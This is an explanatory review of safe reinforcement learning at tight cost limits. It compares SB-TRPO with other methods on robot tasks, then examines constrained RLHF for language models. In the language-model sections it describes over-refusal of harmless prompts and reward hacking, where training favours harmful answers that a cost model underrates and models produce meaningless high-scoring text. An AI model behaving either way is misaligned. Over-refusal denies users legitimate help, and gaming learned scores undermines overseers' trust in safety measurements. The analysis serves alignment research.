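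On Swimmer, robots trained with the same cost limit exceeded the speed limit in nearly every episode, as one would expect of methods that use their whole allowance. SB-TRPO, which doesn't require choosing a cost limit, had a safety probability of 0.98 there. This supports the argument by Wagner and colleagues that a positive cost limit needs separate tuning for each task.

They also say that the higher limit reduced safety on the easier tasks without substantially improving reward. But in their results for Car Circle, two methods did gain substantial reward. CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 while its safety probability fell from 0.99 to 0.54, and C-TRPO's safe reward rose from 0.54 to 11 while its safety probability fell from 0.97 to 0.69. A limit between 0 and 15 might have given a better balance, but the experiment tested only those two values.

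### How much the safety bias matters

SB-TRPO also requires choosing a safety bias $\beta$. Wagner and colleagues tried values from 0.6 to 0.9 and found that higher values gave safer policies with less reward, along a nearly straight line. Most of the other methods fell below this line or earned negative reward. The researchers conclude that SB-TRPO isn't overly sensitive to $\beta$.

A second experiment suggests that the policy can be quite sensitive to $\beta$. The main version of SB-TRPO doesn't use a second network to estimate advantages, which makes its updates about 30 times faster. When Wagner and colleagues used such a network on Car Goal, raising $\beta$ from 0.75 to 0.8 increased the safety probability from 0.40 to 0.62 and cut the safe reward from 5.9 to 2.3. The main version at $\beta = 0.75$ had a safety probability of 0.66 and a safe reward of 1.4, so the same value of $\beta$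 can give very different policies depending on how the method estimates advantages.

On Swimmer, the version with the network had a safety probability of 1.0 at $\beta = 0.75$, but its safe reward was 0.67 ± 8.1, compared with 48 ± 26 for the main version. Raising $\beta$ slightly to 0.8 didn't make the two versions equivalent, since the safe reward was then 18 ± 35.

### Why violations remain

Wagner and colleagues think the remaining violations on the hard tasks come partly from problems that all the methods share. In the Goal and Push tasks, the robot incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so most updates carry little information about near misses. The gradient estimates are also noisy.

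A complete lack of cost data can't be the main reason SB-TRPO stopped where it did on Point Goal. Each update used 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes, and 32% of episodes were still unsafe, so an average batch contained about six unsafe episodes. A lack of cost data would be a more plausible explanation if violations were rare, because most batches of this size would then contain none.

The form of the policy may also contribute. SafePO's policy adds the same amount of random noise to the robot's actions in every state, so the robot can't learn to act precisely near a hazard and more freely elsewhere. Driving away from the hazards leaves more room for error, which may be one reason the most cautious methods ended with negative reward.

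Training may also have been too short. Wagner and colleagues extended the run by 125% on Point Button, a task outside the main comparison, and SB-TRPO kept improving in both reward and safety. For practical use, they recommend adding safeguards that run while the robot is working, because training alone doesn't make it safe enough.

### How fair the comparison was

Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO and ran the comparison themselves. They chose $\beta$ after a small search but left the other methods at SafePO's default settings, apart from the limit. Those defaults may work poorly with a limit of zero. For instance, PPO-Lagrangian started with a multiplier of 0.001, and when the limit is zero, the multiplier can rise but not fall. A search over starting values and learning rates might have improved its results.

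They found no public code for the switching methods CRPO and PCRPO, or for APPO, a multiplier method with an added quadratic penalty, so they left all three out. PCRPO is an important omission because it also tries to improve reward and cost together. Other researchers have run such methods. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) includes a version of CRPO in tests on industrial planning problems, and Belouadah and colleagues list APPO among the methods they compared with CSPO.

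### Other tests at tight limits

In an earlier comparison, *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (2023), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also aimed for zero cost. They tested a different group of five safe learning methods, including one of their own, on six tasks. They measured the percentage of steps with a violation after training rather than the number of unsafe episodes.

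On a pole-balancing task, three of the five methods had violations in at most 0.03% of steps. On a Safety Gym navigation task, all five had violations in 1.5% to 5.2% of steps. The safest method there was the paper's own, with a reward of 6.4, while the least safe earned 13.6, about the same as an agent that ignored safety. Wagner and colleagues also found that near-zero cost was achievable on easy tasks but not on navigation, and that the safest navigation policy gave up much of the reward.

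A more recent test used a limit close to zero, though on much simpler problems. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with its own method, which blocks unsafe actions. The comparison used a limit of 0.5 because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to perform poorly with very small limits. Even at this limit, neither converged within a million steps in four of the environments.

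In two easier environments, CPO reached the best policy while staying roughly within the limit, but it learned much more slowly than the proposed method. PPO-Lagrangian converged in neither, probably because its multiplier adjusted too slowly. Each result is an average of only three runs. The test supports the claim that standard methods have trouble when the limit is near zero, but CPO's success with a limit of 0.5 suggests that a small allowance can sometimes keep CPO from getting stuck at a low reward.

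Other recent comparisons use higher limits. *SGPC* (2026) lowers the limit to 15 and 5 on Safety Gymnasium. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used a limit of 25 on a new benchmark where training is up to 200 times faster than on comparable older ones. They gave each method 500 million steps and ten runs, then measured the final policy over 128 fresh episodes, a stronger test than using the last episodes of training. None of the seven safe learning methods, including CRPO, was best on all eight tasks. SB-TRPO was not among them, so this benchmark does not test its lead at zero.

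Even a limit of 25 can be hard to meet. Sun and colleagues tested CPO, their own method and three others on Point Goal at medium difficulty, and all five had average costs between 26 and 30. They switched off the policy's random noise for these tests, which can change the results considerably. On a circling task, their method earned a reward of about 47 during training and 96 without the noise.

CPO averaged a reward of 20 on Point Goal in that study, compared with $-1.5$ in the test by Wagner and colleagues. The easier level and the lack of noise probably account for some of the gap. The limit also matters, since raising it from 0 to 15 on the harder level turned CPO's safe reward from negative to slightly positive.

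## Do the same arguments hold for language models trained against a learned cost?

A language model is also a policy. The prompt is its start state, each token (a word or part of one) is an action, and the finished answer is the trajectory. Developers can't measure directly whether an answer is harmful, so they train a second network on human judgements and use its score as the cost.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) already uses a learned reward. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty on the language model's KL divergence from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage.

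### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of RLHF with a cost constraint. Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They then ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

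The reward model $R(x,y)$ scores the helpfulness of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the cost model $C(x,y)$ scores its harmfulness. Both learn from the rankings. The cost model also learns from the safe and unsafe labels, which set its zero point so that the cost is positive for answers the model classifies as harmful and negative for those it classifies as harmless.

Dai and colleagues wanted $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every answer, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. Instead, they limited the average cost and adjusted a multiplier during training, as in the Lagrangian method described earlier. The multiplier can fall even when the limit is zero, because costs can be negative.

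The researchers trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, with average-cost limits of 0, −3 and −3. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still made the latest model give harmful answers, and added these to the training data. According to human annotators, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the answers became more helpful. The multiplier also balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed weights on cost. But the improvement over the three rounds combines the effects of the multiplier, the new prompts and the stricter limits.

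*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier update to models that also read images, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead.

### Refusing as a least-cost answer

If all harmless answers have zero cost, a model that refuses every prompt ties with one that answers every prompt helpfully and safely. The two-step example has the same kind of tie. Engaging with a question corresponds to entering the room, and giving harmful details corresponds to the unsafe action. Suppose that on some prompt the reference model refuses half the time, gives a safe and helpful answer 10% of the time, and gives a harmful one 40% of the time.

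With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ and a price $\lambda$ on cost, the best policy for each prompt is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) uses this form to show that training for helpfulness first and safety second can, in theory, reach the same policy as training for both together. Its method is called SACPO.

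Without a reward, a very high penalty removes the harmful answers and leaves the other two in their original proportions. The model refuses five times out of six, which matches the result of the cost-only natural gradient in the two-step example. If a helpful answer earns a reward of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the weight of the safe, helpful answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the model almost always gives that answer.

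This calculation treats each prompt separately, but one network handles all prompts. Training it to refuse a harmful request can therefore make it refuse harmless requests that look similar. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that a model is more likely to refuse harmless questions that are close in meaning to phrases it has learned to refuse. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, mix harmless prompts into their safety training to keep the model from refusing everything.

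Reward and cost may conflict less often for language models than in robot tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that training on reward alone produced the less harmful answer in 60.7% of comparisons with the initial model. Safe RLHF did so in 76.5%. The paper concludes that helpfulness and harmlessness tend to go together. But an average over prompts can hide strong conflict on the few requests where the most helpful answer is also the most dangerous.

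### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

An average cost of zero no longer guarantees safety, because the cost model in Safe RLHF can give negative costs. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts. If the answer to the first has a cost of −10 and the answer to the second has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful.

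The proposed remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$. The average is then zero only if the model gives a harmful answer with probability zero, so the earlier equivalence holds again. As with any hard constraint, Slater's condition fails and the penalty weight can only rise.

RePO splits each batch of answers by the sign of their cost. Harmless answers contribute only a reward term to the update. Harmful ones contribute a reward term minus $\lambda$ times a cost term, with the difference divided by $1 + \lambda$ to keep the scale similar. RePO sets the objective separately for each answer, whereas CRPO uses one objective for the whole update.

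Peng and colleagues tested RePO on two models. In the table, the cost model and GPT-4o (a language model used as a judge) rated answers to different sets of prompts, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, initial | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
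| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, initial | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF shows how safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average cost. Its average was well below zero, yet the cost model classified 23% of its answers as harmful. RePO reduced this to 8.5% and slightly raised the helpfulness score, which Safe RLHF lowered. For Alpaca, Peng and colleagues compared RePO with the public model beaver-v1.0, not with the later versions that Dai and colleagues trained against further attacks.

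In another experiment, Peng and colleagues chose prompts on which the initial model already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half its answers were harmful. At the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still harmful with the average constraint, compared with only a few with RePO.

RePO doesn't remove all harmful answers either. Its theorem shows that the rectified problem is equivalent to the strict one if the penalty weight can grow without limit, but the experiments capped this weight at 15 for Alpaca and 80 for Llama. The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches the solution, and the cost gradient still fades as harmful answers become rarer.

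### Testing the finished model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test after training. They set aside some prompts, train the model under a stricter version of the cost limit, and then measure its costs on the prompts they set aside. If $\bar C$ is the average of $m$ measured costs and $s$ their standard deviation, the model passes a limit $d$ when

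$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le d,$$

where the constant $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chosen error rate. If the model fails, the method returns no model.

This guarantee carries over to large networks because it doesn't depend on whether training converged. It bounds the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large samples unless a few extreme costs dominate. It also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, but Chittepu and colleagues warn that attackers may rephrase their requests to evade detection.

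In 30 trials with an allowed error rate of 10%, the method never returned an unsafe model. By the formula for clean records given earlier, 30 successes rule out a failure rate above about 9.5%, so the trials barely support the promised 10%. A second experiment tested five cost limits, with one run for each. Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest limits, while the new method met all five.

The test uses average cost, so it can't detect when negative costs offset positive ones. Suppose half of 4,000 test answers cost −10 and half cost 5. At an error rate of 10%, the upper bound on the average cost is about −2.35, so the model passes if the limit is zero. Counting harmful answers instead would avoid this. If none of the 4,000 answers were harmful, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share would be about 0.075%.

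*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Ideally, the new model would be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost level, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. In practice, the paper's method, RAD, sorts each model's costs, compares them at matching ranks, and requires the total improvement to reach a set amount.

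This total counts improvements but leaves out ranks where the cost has risen. Suppose half of the reference model's answers cost −1 and half cost 5, while half of the new model's cost −11 and half cost 6. The total improvement averages 5 per answer, although the harmful half is worse. The paper acknowledges that the measure doesn't certify dominance, and it allows a designer to give more weight to the highest costs. It reports that the resulting answers are less harmful than Safe RLHF's and competitive in helpfulness.

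### When the cost model is wrong

All these methods rely on the cost model to detect harm. After three rounds of data collection, the combined cost model of Dai and colleagues correctly classified 85.83% of test answers as safe or unsafe, and identified the more harmful of two answers 70.44% of the time. The annotators agreed on safety in only 66.53% of cases, so some of these errors may come from inconsistent labels.

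As with the predicted costs discussed earlier, training favours answers whose cost the model underestimates. If the cost model assigns −2 to a politely worded harmful answer and −1 to an honest refusal, minimising the predicted cost selects the harmful answer. Peng and colleagues mention a related problem, in which models produce meaningless text that scores well, and reduce it by carefully scaling the reward and cost terms.

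A guarantee still holds if the errors are small for every policy. Let $\hat J_c$ be the expected learned cost, and suppose that it never differs from the true expected cost $J_c$ by more than $e$. If $\hat\pi$ minimises the learned cost and $\pi^*$ the true cost, then

$$J_c(\hat\pi) \le \hat J_c(\hat\pi) + e \le \hat J_c(\pi^*) + e \le J_c(\pi^*) + 2e.$$

Minimizing the learned cost therefore gives a policy whose true cost is within $2e$ of the safest policy's. But a learned cost that is accurate on answers from earlier models may not meet this condition, because training can produce answers unlike any in the test data. Dai and colleagues reduce this risk by collecting new labels in each round.

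Errors in the average score also affect the multiplier. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) studies this effect in a two-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. Training sets a 10% limit on harmful answers to harmful prompts and a separate 10% limit on refusals of harmless ones. The second limit makes refusing everything infeasible.

If a scorer overstates the true rate by $b$ and the multiplier settles strictly between zero and its maximum, the measured rate equals the limit $\varepsilon$, so the true rate is $\varepsilon - b$. One scorer in the study gave an average refusal probability of 18% when the labelled rate was 2%. With that 16-point gap, a measured rate of 10% would require a true rate of −6%, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and discouraged refusals even though the model rarely refused harmless prompts.

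With a limit of zero, the multiplier would keep rising even for a perfectly safe model if the scorer always overstated harm. Measured harm could also fall to zero while the model still gave some harmful answers that the scorer missed.

Han corrects the average with a function fitted to labelled answers. The correction changes the scores that determine the penalty and multiplier but leaves the original scores in the reward. On 1,037 adversarial prompts, the average share of harmful answers over three runs was 8.9% without limits, 7.6% with uncorrected limits and 4.8% with corrected limits. On 100 harmless test prompts, the model trained with corrected limits refused 4.0%, compared with 1.3% for the model trained without limits. In one run with corrected limits, the estimated rates stayed within three percentage points of the labelled rates after the early updates, which is accurate enough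 for a limit of 10% but not for a limit near zero.

The study also found that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, can cancel the multiplier $\lambda$. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two answers have harm scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and the reward is 1 minus $(1+\lambda)$ times the score. At $\lambda = 0$ the rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, and at $\lambda = 9$ they are −1 and −3. GRPO standardises both pairs to 1 and −1, so raising $\lambda$ doesn't change the update. Han avoids this by omitting the division or standardising reward and cost separately before applying the multiplier.

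### Which proofs still apply

Training a language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum answer length is a finite problem. But a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and answers of up to 512 tokens allow more than $10^{2000}$ possible answers, so sample-size bounds that grow with the number of states are useless here. Even with the exact updates that its convergence proof requires, SB-TRPO would minimise the learned cost, and minimising that cost need not minimise harm.

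A large enough finite weight on the cost no longer gives exactly the least possible cost either. With a KL penalty, the formula above assigns a positive probability to every answer that the reference model might produce, so raising the weight makes harmful answers rarer but never impossible. The network's softmax probabilities are also never zero, so the model cannot satisfy a hard constraint on any prompt with a possible harmful answer unless the sampling program excludes unlikely tokens.

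*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) claims that the last policy of training also converges in constrained RLHF when the updates use a correction related to the one in ReLOAD. Such a result would address swings in the multiplier, but not errors in the cost model.

The recent experimental evidence is still limited. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues used models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its constrained method on a model with only 70 million. Many of the safety scores come from learned cost models or other language models, which may make the same mistakes as the cost used in training.
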